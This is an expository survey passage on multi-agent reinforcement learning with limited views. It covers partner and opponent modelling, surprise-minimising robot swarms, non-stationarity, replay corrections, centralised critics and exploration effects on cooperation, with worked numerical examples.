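Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that identifies a team's strategy and its task. They used foraging and predator–prey on grids of up to 10 × 10 cells, which give almost a million states, and the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch. Each team used one of three strategies, such as always heading for the nearest target, and each task assigned every member a side from which to approach. In every setting, the classifier had identified the right combination of strategy and task by the end, and it recognised the task sooner than the strategy.

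The agent's usefulness was scored on a scale where the original team's speed was 1 and a random replacement's was 0. RecBayes scored at least 0.9 in 10 of 12 settings with one learning algorithm and 11 of 12 with another. Because a random agent is extremely slow, an agent can score highly on this scale and still be much slower than the original team. In the larger predator–prey grid with an unknown task, the original team needed 12 steps on average, and agents that knew the task needed 16 or 17.5. RecBayes needed 59 or 79 steps, for scores of 0.89 and 0.85. Mistaking the task probably added many steps because each member had to approach from its assigned side.

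How useful it is to predict a partner's type depends on how distinct the types are. Papoudakis and colleagues' classifier of partner policies nearly matched LIAM in double speaker–listener, where the ten partners used clearly different messages. In the other two environments, it could not tell the partners apart and its returns were lower. When they raised the number of partners in double speaker–listener to 100 by combining every message code with every way of moving, LIAM's lead over the classifier grew. An agent may need only a few features of its partner's behaviour, such as its message code, and these can be easier to learn than a label for the whole policy.

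### Partners outside the training data

All six methods learn from the behaviour of particular partners, and their main tests use the same partners or the same kind of team.

| Method | What it predicts | Extra data in training | Input in use | Partners in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAM | others' observations and actions | others' observations and actions | own history | the policies used in training |
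| MARO | the team's next observations | everyone's observations | own history and messages that arrive | the team that trained together |
| BEPAL | others' motion and rewards, prey, obstacles | the true state | own history and messages | copies of the same policy |
| AIM | teammates' actions | teammates' actions | own history | the team that trained together |
| Allocentric belief | teammates' positions or group shape | true positions | history of the witness | copies of the same policy, same witness |
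| RecBayes | which known team and task | labels for team and task | own history | the teams used in training |

BEPAL transferred to new surroundings. Agents trained on a 12 × 12 map needed 54.6 steps on a 20 × 20 map with twice as many obstacles, while agents trained on the larger map needed 55.2. But the teammates were still copies of the same policy. Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly exclude new teams, and Mehlman and colleagues leave open what happens if the witness changes its behaviour or tries to mislead the team.

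A predictor trained with one partner can be confidently wrong about another because the same history may mean something different. If robot 1 has trained only with robots that stop when the side aisle is full, it will treat a stopped robot as a sign of a full aisle, and a new robot that stops to save power would mislead it. Similarly, in the prediction game in the previous section, replacing two of the four agents cut the scores roughly in half. The problem is worse when an agent's neighbours change during a single episode.

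An agent can become confident that its partner is of a certain type even when the right type is missing from its list. Albrecht and Stone warn that Bayesian beliefs over types measure only how well each type explains the data compared with the others. Suppose robot 1 knows two types, one that waits at the junction in 90 per cent of encounters and one that waits in 30 per cent, but the real robot 2 waits in 60 per cent. If robot 1 starts with equal probabilities and sees 30 waits in 50 encounters, Bayes' rule gives the second type a probability of 99.7 per cent. Robot 1 would then expect robot 2 to wait about half as often as it does.

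A statistical test can detect this error. If the second type were correct, we would expect about 15 waits in 50 encounters, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so 30 waits would be very unlikely. Albrecht and Stone describe agents that run such tests while they act, and suggest that an agent that keeps rejecting its model could learn a new one or switch to a cautious default policy. An agent with a limited view sees fewer of its partner's choices, so it takes longer to discover that its model is wrong.

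## When does predicting other agents improve behaviour?

Predicting another agent helps only when the prediction leads to a better action. Suppose robot 1 can either wait short of the junction or drive on. Driving on saves 3 time steps if robot 2 turns into the side aisle, but adds 20 if robot 2 keeps coming, because both robots then have to back out of the corridor. Robot 2 turns off in 60 per cent of encounters, so without a prediction robot 1 does best to wait every time.

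Waiting is still better for robot 1 if its predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not robot 2 turns. When the predictor predicts a turn, robot 2 turns with probability 0.48/0.56, or 0.86, but driving on beats waiting only if that probability is above 20/23, or 0.87. If robot 1 drives on whenever the predictor predicts a turn, it loses an average of 0.16 steps per encounter compared with always waiting. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, it gains 0.82 steps per encounter, and with a perfect one it gains 1.8.

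An agent can therefore predict others well without behaving well, or the reverse. Researchers have studied whether adding a model of other agents raises returns, whether agents form such models without being trained to, and what agents do when they are rewarded for accurate prediction.

### Adding an opponent model to a learner

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, looked for the limits of the benefit of predicting an opponent in a competitive game. Two players collect food on an 11 × 11 grid with walls. A player scores 1 for reaching a food item alone and 0.5 if both arrive together. Each player sees only cells within a radius of 2 or 5, and cannot see through walls. The game is symmetrical, so equally good players each get half the food. One map has five food items close together in the centre, and the other has seven spread out behind walls.

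The opponent model predicts where the other player is heading. It takes up to 50 past observations and the changes between them, which show, for example, that the opponent has just stepped out of view. It outputs a heatmap of the probability that each cell is the opponent's destination. After each game, the algorithm creates training labels by finding where the opponent next collected food and labelling the preceding steps with that cell. This requires the true state, but only during training.

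The learner is a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network. It receives the heatmap as an extra layer over its map of walls and food. If the opponent model and the Q-network are trained together from scratch, the early heatmaps are noise, and the Q-network learns to ignore them and rarely recovers. Petran and Edelkamp therefore trained the opponent model first, on games between hand-written players.

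They compared this learner with one that lacked the heatmap, and varied how far each training update looked ahead. The usual Q-learning update uses a one-step return, which includes one actual reward before relying on an estimate. A three-step return includes three, so a distant food item affects the learned values of earlier decisions after fewer updates.

Both learners trained against a "greedy" player, which heads for the nearest food unless it believes the learner is closer. After training, they also played against one that picks its targets at random and a tracker that sees the whole map and tries to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner does. The table shows, for the sparse map, how many more items per game the learner with the heatmap collected than the plain learner. For the "blanked" columns, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heatmap with zeros after training.

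| Opponent | View radius | Three-step returns | Three-step, blanked | One-step returns | One-step, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Random targets | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Random targets | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

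The largest gains came where the plain learner trained badly. With one-step returns on the sparse map, one of its three runs collapsed at radius 2, and at radius 5 all three finished with only 37 to 46 per cent of an equal share. The table leaves out the collapsed run. No run with the heatmap collapsed. The wider view lowered the plain learner's average from about 2.1 items to 1.7, as the sight range dilemma would suggest, but raised the heatmap learner's from about 2.8 to 3.2.

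In the blanked columns, removing the heatmap eliminated the advantage in five of the six cases with three-step returns, so the learner was relying on the predictions during play. With one-step returns, an advantage remained against every opponent, so part of the benefit had come from steadier training. The test probably overstates how much the learner needed the predictions, because blanking the heatmap also gave it an input it had not seen in training.

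The advantage also held against the player with random targets. The learner had not trained against this player, but the opponent model had seen such players in its preliminary training. Against the tracker, the advantage nearly vanished when the plain learner also trained well. Petran and Edelkamp attribute this to the tracker's goal depending on the learner, which already knows its own position. On the dense map, the gain was at most 0.23 items wherever the plain learner trained successfully, because a player that loses a race there soon finds other food.

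A simpler aid could also provide much of the model's benefit. When both learners received a map of the estimated positions of the food and the opponent, the model's gain against the greedy player fell from 0.96 items to 0.04 at radius 5, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 at radius 2.

The plain learner has no memory of past observations beyond such a map, whereas the heatmap condenses up to 50 of them. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a history rather than from predicting the opponent, and Petran and Edelkamp say they did not separate the two effects. LIAM's lead over recurrent agents without a partner model is better evidence that prediction adds something to memory. Petran and Edelkamp also did only three training runs per setting, against opponents that never learn.

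### Partner models that nobody trained for

A recurrent agent might learn to track its partners simply because doing so increases its reward. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, a 2018 paper, tested this in agents that had to cover different spots on a plane. A linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums of a network's internal values, recovered the other agents' final goals from each agent's hidden layers. But the agents had also developed preferences for particular spots, which made them perform worse with unfamiliar partners. The decoder may have succeeded partly because the agents habitually chose the same goals.

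In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) paired a learning agent with a fixed-policy partner in five small Overcooked kitchens. The partner could put ingredients in the pot or serve soup, and its speed at each job was hidden from the learning agent and varied between episodes. For example, it might act at every step when cooking but only at every ninth step when serving. The learning agent had an extra action that set which job the partner did. It was trained on soup deliveries, with some early rewards for intermediate steps, and had no module or training objective for predicting its partner.

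To find out what the agent's memory contained, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the partner's speed from the memory's values. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent spent more time with its partner. They also compared three training set-ups:

- An agent that met varied partners and could assign their jobs gave the highest probe accuracy.
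- An agent that always trained with the same partner came second.
- An agent that met varied partners but could not assign their jobs came last.

A partner's speed matters less to an agent that cannot respond to it, which is probably why the last agent's memory held so little information about it. When the agent itself acted more than about once every two steps, it settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner.

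Probe accuracy alone is limited evidence. A recurrent network's memory depends on everything it observes, so it can encode a partner's pace even if the agent never uses that information. An untrained network would have been a better control for this than random numbers. The agents' behaviour is stronger evidence. The agent trained with varied partners was more consistent than the comparison agents in giving partners the job they were faster at, and it delivered more soup than either a reactive agent or one trained with a single partner.

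An agent trained by Mon-Williams and colleagues also coped with a change of partner during an episode. They trained it with occasional partner swaps, then replaced a partner that was fast at cooking with one that was fast at serving after 300 of 600 steps. Deliveries fell and then recovered in all three kitchens tested, as the agent moved the new partner to serving.

In a harder version, the agent observed only its own position, its direction and the object it was holding. Its partner was sometimes competent and sometimes acted almost at random. The "blind" agent delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for a reactive agent. The blind agent could only have judged its partner by effects on its own work, such as whether soup was ready when it reached the pot.

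Varied partners give agents a reason to use memory, which they lacked in the benchmark audit of the original Overcooked kitchens, where they trained together and had no hidden traits to infer. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect among self-interested agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained sequence models, networks that choose each action from a record of the interaction so far, against a diverse set of co-players. The agents learned to work out a good response within an episode, without built-in assumptions about how the others learn.

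### When accurate prediction is the reward

The studies so far used prediction to help agents with a task. In the "minimize surprise" method of Hamann, Kaiser and colleagues, a swarm of identical robots instead evolves without a task, and the robots are rewarded only for predicting their own sensor readings.

Each robot carries two small neural networks. The actor receives the robot's current sensor values and its last action, and chooses the next action. The predictor receives the sensor values and the chosen action, and predicts the sensor values one step later. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, define the fitness of a pair of networks as

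F = (1 / TNR) Σₜ Σₙ Σᵣ (1 − |pᵣⁿ(t) − sᵣⁿ(t)|),

where T is the number of time steps, N the number of robots and R the number of sensors per robot. pᵣⁿ(t) is the value that robot n predicted for sensor r at step t, and sᵣⁿ(t) is the actual value. F is the average agreement between the two, and its maximum is 1.

An evolutionary algorithm starts with 50 random pairs of actor and predictor networks. Over 100 generations, it favours pairs with high fitness and randomly changes some of their weights. The fitness formula scores the actor's choices indirectly, so an actor survives only if it produces sensor readings that its predictor forecasts correctly.

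In the main simulation, 100 robots move on a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each has 14 sensors that detect whether nearby cells contain a robot. At every step, a robot must either turn or try to move one cell forward, and the move fails if another robot occupies that cell.

Evolved swarms kept their sensor readings constant in two ways. In some, the robots formed lines, pairs or clusters in which each drove against the robot in front without moving. In others, they spread out and turned on the spot, surrounded by cells that stayed mostly empty. Kaiser and Hamann (2019), in *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise*, found that robots in line-forming swarms on a 20 × 20 grid tried to drive forward in 97 per cent of steps but moved in only about 2 per cent. Almost all robots had stopped changing cells after about 100 steps.

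The patterns depended on how crowded the grid was. On a 15 × 15 grid, 72 per cent of the 50 evolutionary runs ended in clusters of some kind and 20 per cent in lines. On the 20 × 20 grid, 42 per cent ended in scattered robots, 27 per cent in pairs and 25 per cent in lines.

A predictor can score highly without much foresight. If robots stood at random on the 20 × 20 grid, a predictor that always predicted "empty" would be right 75 per cent of the time, while the evolved networks reached a median of 80 per cent. On the more crowded 15 × 15 grid, the same prediction would be right 56 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the evolved networks. The evolved swarms did better because their predictors matched the patterns their own actors produced.

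### Is a predictable swarm useful?

The usual objection to this kind of reward, known as the dark-room problem, is that an agent that only minimizes surprise should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Kaiser and Hamann reply that robots in a swarm are part of each other's surroundings, so their behaviour can stimulate further activity. That explains why patterns form, but most of them are static once formed, which is close to the dark-room outcome.

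Experiments with more realistic robots support the same conclusion. In simulation, ten Thymio II robots (small two-wheeled machines) mostly evolved to stop or to circle on the spot. Randomly generated networks produced more varied behaviour but predicted the robots' sensor readings far less accurately. Kaiser and Hamann also ran evolution on four real robots in an arena scattered with small wooden cubes, testing each candidate for ten seconds in runs of about 65 minutes. One of the five runs ended early because of connection errors. In three of the other four, the robots cleared the cubes out of their way and drove in circles, and in the fourth they drove backwards. The median fitness was 0.91.

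Kaiser and Hamann's better answer to the objection is that a designer can steer the result by fixing some of the predictions. To get lines, they set the predictions for the two cells ahead and the two behind to "occupied" and let the predictor fill in the other ten. The robots then scored well only if they arranged themselves to make the fixed predictions come true.

| Runs that ended in lines | 15 × 15 grid | 20 × 20 grid |
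|---|---|---|
| No predictions fixed | 20% | 25% |
| Four of 14 fixed | 36% | 90% |
| All 14 fixed | 100% | 100% |

The shape of the grid also affected the direction of the lines. With all the predictions fixed, square grids produced horizontal and vertical lines equally often. On an 11 × 18 grid, where 100 robots fit best into horizontal lines, 42 per cent of runs produced mostly horizontal lines and 4 per cent mostly vertical ones.

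When a designer fixes every prediction, no predictor remains, and the fitness function becomes an ordinary objective that describes what each robot should sense. Steering therefore makes the swarm useful by reintroducing a task. It still has a practical advantage, because the designer needs to describe only a robot's immediate surroundings, not the whole formation. Some behaviours were also robust. After Kaiser and Hamann removed 12 robots from a swarm that had formed lines, the share of robots in lines rose from 69 per cent to 80 per cent within 500 steps, close to the original 82 per cent.

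Sensor noise reduced the variety of patterns. When each sensor reading on the 20 × 20 grid had a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, all 20 runs ended with the robots scattered, the pattern that false readings disturb least.

Training can also add a bonus for being predictable, smaller than the task reward. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained agents that each learned a model of how their own observations change. The bonus is higher when what happens next matches what a visible neighbour would have expected. An agent doesn't have its neighbour's model, so it estimates that expectation with its own model, restricted to what both can see. At the junction, such a bonus would favour robots that always give way over robots that sometimes do.

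In a task where three agents with a limited view had to cover three landmarks, agents without the bonus often headed for the same one. Those with it divided the landmarks between them. The average returns are less clear-cut:

| Training reward | Three equal agents | Four agents of two sizes and speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 139 | 284 |
| Task and curiosity (surprising outcomes) | 134 | 286 |
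| Task and predictability to itself | 156 | 292 |
| Task and predictability to neighbours | 141 | 312 |

With three identical agents, rewarding each one for being predictable to its neighbours added almost nothing, and rewarding it when its own model predicted its next observation well worked better. Being predictable to neighbours did help in a mixed team, whose agents differed in size and speed. When Ma and colleagues enlarged that team to six, curiosity did best, possibly because such agents are harder to predict. In three of four competitive tasks, agents did best when they were rewarded for surprising their opponents.

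### What makes a model worth its cost

How accurate a model of other agents must be to improve behaviour depends on the method that uses it. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, a 2020 study of a real-time strategy game, tested two planners with opponent models of varying accuracy. A planner that evolves sequences of actions gained only from an accurate model. With a less accurate one, it did better by assuming that the opponent would do nothing. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations, almost always gained, even from a poor model.

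Errors also accumulate when a planner looks further ahead. If a model predicts each of an opponent's moves correctly with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row is about 0.60. In *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021), learned opponent models introduced such errors. Using the models for only part of each simulated sequence matched the performance of training with real opponents throughout, while requiring fewer interactions with them.

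In a contest, the gain from prediction also depends on the opponent. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025) describes a pursuit game in which outcomes split about 47 to 53 per cent when neither player had an opponent model. Whichever player received one gained an advantage.

Learning an explicit model of other agents usually requires extra data about them during training. A model can also emerge by itself, as in the Overcooked experiments, but this requires a varied set of partners and a task in which the agent can use what it learns. Neither approach is likely to be worthwhile if the partner's behaviour has little effect on the agent's best action, as on the dense food map, or if the agent can already work out that behaviour from what it knows, as with the tracker.

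Before adding prediction, a designer can estimate its possible benefit by training two learners with the same memory, giving only one of them the other agents' true next actions or destinations, and comparing how well they do. Tao and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for memory.

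## Why does a limited view make learning unstable, and can it ever make learning steadier?

Most of the partners in the previous section followed fixed policies. When all the agents are learning, each one's partners change during training, so the same action in the same situation can bring a different result later on, even though the rules of the environment stay the same. This is called non-stationarity. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first responds with rock, and the two can keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

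Nothing is hidden from these players except each other's next move. A limited view gives the experienced world a second way to change.

### The world that one agent experiences

Suppose agent 1 has the history h₁ and takes action a₁. Like robot 1 at the junction, it does not know the state s, the partner's history h₂ or the partner's action a₂, so its expected reward is an average over all of them:

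R₁(h₁, a₁) = Σ P(s, h₂ | h₁) · π₂(a₂ | h₂) · R(s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over every s, h₂ and a₂. The probability of its next observation, o₁′, is a similar average that also runs over the next state s′:

P₁(o₁′ | h₁, a₁) = Σ P(s, h₂ | h₁) · π₂(a₂ | h₂) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · O₁(o₁′ | a₁, a₂, s′).

R, T and O₁ are rules of the environment and stay fixed, but the partner's policy π₂ changes whenever the partner learns. The belief P(s, h₂ | h₁) changes too because, as in the tiger problem, it depends on how the partner acted earlier. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) derived a value equation of this kind in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by treating the partners' histories as part of a larger hidden state. If every agent saw the full state, the equation would not need the belief, and only π₂(a₂ | s) would change.

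For example, suppose a robot can either lift a heavy load or do a small job by itself. Lifting gives a reward of 10 if an unseen partner also lifts and −2 if it does not, and the small job always gives 1. If the partner lifts with probability p, the expected reward for lifting is 10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2. This is 0.4 when p = 0.2 and 7.6 when p = 0.8, although the robot's observation is the same in both cases. Lifting is the better choice only when p is above 0.25.

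The probability p is the chance that the partner reaches the load in time multiplied by the chance that it then lifts. Suppose the partner arrives in time in 25 per cent of cases and then lifts with probability 0.8, so p = 0.2. If it learns a faster route and always arrives in time, p rises to 0.8, even though its rule for lifting has not changed. If the robot could see the partner, the faster route would not change the value of lifting, which would be 7.6 when the partner was at the load and −2 when it was not. But even with a full view, the value would change if the partner started to lift less often when at the load.

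Each robot's response also affects the other's. Suppose both are learning with these payoffs. If each starts by lifting with probability 0.2, lifting is worth less than the small job, so both lift less often and end up earning 1 instead of 10. If each starts at 0.3, lifting is worth 1.6 and both learn to lift. Simultaneous learning can therefore settle on a poor result, or it can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

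### When stored experience goes stale

Deep Q-learning usually relies on experience replay. The algorithm stores past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it, which steadies training and uses each step many times. If partners are also learning, some of the stored steps reflect how they used to behave. Suppose half of a robot's stored lifts date from when its partner lifted with probability 0.8, and half from when the probability was 0.2. The average reward across these lifts is 4, so lifting looks better than the small job. But if the partner's current probability is 0.2, lifting now earns an average of only 0.4.

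Foerster and colleagues tested two corrections in 2017. One is importance weighting, which multiplies the training error for each stored step by

π₂(a₂) now / π₂(a₂) when the step was stored.

If the partner's probability of lifting has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, a stored step in which it lifted gets a weight of 4, and a stored step in which it did not lift gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted average is 0.2 × 4 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.25 × (−2) = 7.6, which is the correct value. The method needs a record of the partner's action probabilities, which centralised training can supply.

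Under partial observability the correction is only approximate, because these weights don't account for the change in the belief. In the example, the partner learned a faster route but still lifts with the same probability whenever it is at the load. Every weight is therefore 1, and the stored lifts still average 0.4 even though lifting is now worth 7.6.

The other correction, a fingerprint, adds the training iteration and the exploration rate (how often agents try random actions) to each agent's input. A network can then learn separate values for early and later partners instead of an average of the two. These two numbers can be enough because the network only has to distinguish the partner policies in its memory, which occurred in a single sequence.

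Foerster and colleagues tested both corrections, fingerprints and importance weights, on StarCraft battles with three or five marines a side. The exploration rate fell from 1.0 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes. Agents without a replay memory did worst, so replaying stale experience still helped. With reactive networks, fingerprints improved results greatly and importance weights slightly. As exploration fell, most of the weights became very small, so only a few stored steps had much effect on training.

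Recurrent networks gained less from the corrections, and in the battles with three marines neither correction helped them. They already had some information about the stage of training from the units' movements, which are more random early on. A simple linear model could estimate the exploration rate from a recurrent network's memory, even if the network had trained without a fingerprint. An explicit model of other agents can also steady training, as it did for Petran and Edelkamp's learners.

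A fingerprint works when partners change along with the training schedule. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use the team's returns to detect changes that happen at unknown times. Two agents learned a speaker–listener task, and at episode 20,000 the researchers changed either the landmarks' colours or which landmark was the goal. The detector smooths the returns, measures how much the smoothed values fluctuate and compares recent fluctuations with earlier ones.

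The detector took about 250 episodes to flag the goal change and 260 for the colour change, after raising around ten false alarms in each case. Without the fluctuation step, it reacted within about 100 episodes for the goal and 50 for the colours, but raised about 300 false alarms beforehand. When it used the raw returns, it missed each kind of change in two of three runs. It is probably less suited to partners that are learning, because it responds mainly to abrupt changes and such partners usually change gradually.

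### What a centralised critic does and does not remove

Papoudakis and colleagues describe centralised critics as a step towards dealing with non-stationarity, because a critic that receives every agent's observations and actions does not face unexpected changes in the environment's dynamics. In the load example, such a critic learns that lifting together gives a reward of 10 and lifting alone gives −2, and neither value changes when the partner learns. A decentralised critic learns a single value for lifting. The true value rises from 0.4 to 7.6 as the partner improves, and the critic's estimate can lag behind it. In longer tasks a centralised critic's values change too, because they include rewards that depend on every agent's later choices.

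The actor still has to choose without knowing what its partner will do. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues proved that accurate centralised and decentralised critics, both based on histories, give an actor the same update on average. The reason is that

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) | h₁, a₁].

The decentralised value is the centralised value averaged over the partner's possible histories and actions. A decentralised critic does this averaging while it learns, whereas with a centralised critic the averaging happens across the actor's updates. Suppose the partner lifts with probability 0.2. A centralised critic gives lifting a value of 10 when the partner lifts and −2 when it doesn't. The average is still 0.4, so the actor still learns to do the small job.

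Lyu and colleagues confirmed this in the Climb Game. Two agents earn 11 if both choose the first of three actions and 5 if both choose the third, but lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Agents with either kind of critic settled on the actions that earn 5, while a single controller that chose both actions found the pair that earns 11.

The centralised critic's updates are also at least as noisy as the decentralised critic's. In the load example, its value for lifting has a variance of 23 (0.2 × 0.8 × 12²) from the partner's choices alone, while an accurate decentralised critic always gives 0.4. The partner's observations add noise too. In a guessing game by Lyu and colleagues, each of two agents receives a random bit and tries to match the other's. The team gets 10 if both succeed, −10 if both fail and 0 otherwise. Neither agent can do better than chance, so the decentralised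 value is always 0, while the centralised value is −10, 0 or 10, with a variance of 50.

All of this assumes that the critics are accurate, and a centralised critic can be easier to keep accurate when policies change. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore describes the choice as a trade-off in which a centralised critic gives steadier values but noisier policy updates, so neither kind should always perform better. In the later paper, Lyu and colleagues found no significant differences on most of the popular benchmarks, but decentralised critics did better in environments that favour stable policies.

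Many methods use a centralised critic that receives the true state but not the agents' histories, which can make the updates wrong on average as well as noisy. In the earlier tiger policy, both agents listen twice and then open a door. Its expected total reward from the start is −16.175 if the episode ends when a door opens. A critic that receives only the tiger's position gives listening a value of −18.175, because its input does not include how often the agents have already listened.

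The error can be much larger. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is worth about 17.9, but the critic's value for listening is still −18.175. Training with such a critic can fail to reward agents for gathering information.

A critic that receives the histories and the state avoids this bias. In theory its updates are the noisiest, but Lyu and colleagues recommend it because it is often easier to train accurately. They also found that state-only critics do little harm in tasks where little is hidden from the agents, including many common benchmarks.

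### How long does learned behaviour stay useful?

None of these corrections stops partners from changing, so an agent also needs to know how long it can rely on what it has learned. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, studied this for patterns of behaviour that most successful episodes share, such as fetching a key before reaching a door. The coverage of a pattern is the share of successful episodes that contain it. After E updates of the partner's policy, a pattern's coverage is at least

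c₀ − (H − 1)(D₁ + … + D_E) / p₀,

where c₀ is its initial coverage and H − 1 is the largest number of moves in an episode. Dₑ is the most that update e changes the partner's action probabilities in any state, and p₀ is the initial share of episodes that succeed. The bound holds while the drift, the term before the division by p₀, remains smaller than p₀c₀. Dividing by p₀ makes patterns from rare successes more fragile.

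Suppose a pattern occurs in 95 per cent of successes and the designer wants to keep it above 80 per cent. An episode has at most ten moves, half of all episodes succeed, and each update changes the partner's probabilities by at most 0.0001. The pattern then stays above 80 per cent for at least 0.15 × 0.5 / (10 × 0.0001) = 75 updates. If only a tenth of episodes succeed, the guarantee falls to 15 updates.

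The size of each change is roughly proportional to the partner's learning rate η, so the pattern's guaranteed lifetime is proportional to 1/η, and halving the learning rate doubles it. The actual lifetime can be longer, because a partner that stops learning may leave the pattern intact forever. Malenfant also proved that if the partner keeps changing in a direction that erodes the pattern, the actual lifetime is of order 1/η too. In a simulated corridor with two routes, the lifetime was almost exactly proportional to 1/η.

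Evidence from learned partners is weaker. In eight pairings on a foraging task, the fall in a pattern's coverage over three checkpoints predicted later failures with the old partner. Its average precision, which measures how well a signal ranks coming failures above other cases, was 0.971, compared with 0.743 for the trend in returns. But Malenfant first tried the planned measure, based on the level of coverage, which scored only 0.526, then chose this one and tested it on the same pairings. Two larger tests with designs fixed in advance supported monitoring coverage, but neither involved learning partners.

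The guarantee also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that partners stay fixed within each episode. With a limited view, the agent's belief about hidden states and histories changes too, and the guarantee would need a separate limit on that change. If neighbours leave and others replace them, the policies an agent faces can change much more than they would in one small update.

### How exploration can undermine cooperation

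When agents share one policy, every update changes all of an agent's partners at once. Weng and Lee (2026) studied this in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid whose edges wrap around. At each step, every agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 1 + D and the cooperator loses D, so a larger D makes the dilemma harsher.

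All the agents use and train the same deep Q-network. Its input contains only the last actions of the agent and its four neighbours, not the stage of training. Agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and the temperature τ sets how much they explore. If Q is 0.1 higher for cooperating than for defecting, an agent cooperates 73 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1 but only 52 per cent at τ = 1. The researchers lowered τ during 95,000 training steps, then measured cooperation for 5,000 steps without learning.

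Averaged over 30 runs per setting, cooperation fell steadily as either early exploration or D increased. The difference between the values of cooperating and defecting also shrank towards zero as exploration increased. Training was stable, with finite values and no sign of oscillation, but the agents settled on a poor result, like the robots that give up on lifting.

Weng and Lee then tested whether the missing information about training was part of the cause. They added the temperature, a signal of training progress, or both to each agent's input and left everything else unchanged:

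| Added to the input | Cooperation as exploration increases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | falls steadily |
| Temperature | slightly better at low and medium exploration, worse than no signal at high exploration |
| Training progress | much better in a narrow middle range, then falls sharply |
| Both | stable, and rises slightly |

These signals closely resemble the two numbers in Foerster and colleagues' fingerprint, which also distinguished early partners from late ones. Weng and Lee's explanation is that the same observation means different things at different times. Four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation at one stage and random exploration at another.

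Weng and Lee also blame the shared network, but the evidence for this is less clear. When they divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, more exploration no longer steadily lowered the harshest dilemma in which agents still cooperated. But the groups cooperated much less overall, so they had to define collapse as cooperation below 15 per cent for the groups and below 55 per cent for the single network. The pattern of connections also mattered, as cooperation stayed low at every level of exploration when some links connected distant parts of the population.

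### Five tasks with a limited view

Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, found that a limited view sometimes makes learning steadier. Their agents are Q-learners that treat each observation as if it were the state. To separate the effects of the limited view from random variation, Barfuss and Mann calculate each update from exact averages, as if the agents had used their current policies infinitely often before changing them. The update is

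Xₜ₊₁(o, a) ∝ Xₜ(o, a) · exp(αβ δ̄(o, a)),

where X(o, a) is the probability of action a after observation o, α is the learning rate, and β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher values. A low β means more exploration. The term δ̄ is the average gap between the result of an action and its current estimate. Calculating it requires the two averages derived at the start of this section, over the states that fit an observation and over the other agents' policies. In one of the tasks, an ordinary learner that collected large batches of experience closely followed the calculated path.

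The five tasks produced very different results:

| Task | What is hard to observe | Effect of the limited view |
|---|---|---|
| One agent must keep switching between two states | which state it is in | can cause a repeating cycle with the worst possible reward |
| One agent crosses a small grid | everything except walls to its east and west | much lower reward; works best with more exploration and less weight on future rewards |
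| One agent harvests a resource that regrows | the exact size of the stock | often about 10 per cent faster learning; usually lower reward, but about 1 per cent higher in a few cases |
| Two agents face one of two social dilemmas | which dilemma it is | can make mutual cooperation stable if both are equally uncertain |
| Two agents take penalty kicks | who is the kicker and who is the keeper | can steady learning that is otherwise chaotic or cyclic |

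In the switching task, an agent that explored little and observed only noise learned to choose "left" almost every time. This trapped it in the left state with an average reward of about −1, so it learned to choose "right" and got stuck in the right state. It repeated this cycle indefinitely, even though no other agent was present. With more exploration, it learned to choose at random and earned 0, the best any reactive policy can do with such observations. When it remembered its last action, it learned to alternate within two updates and earned 1. The cycle arises partly because the calculation ignores the rare reward the agent gets for moving between states when its policy changes. Learners that update more often may therefore escape the cycle.

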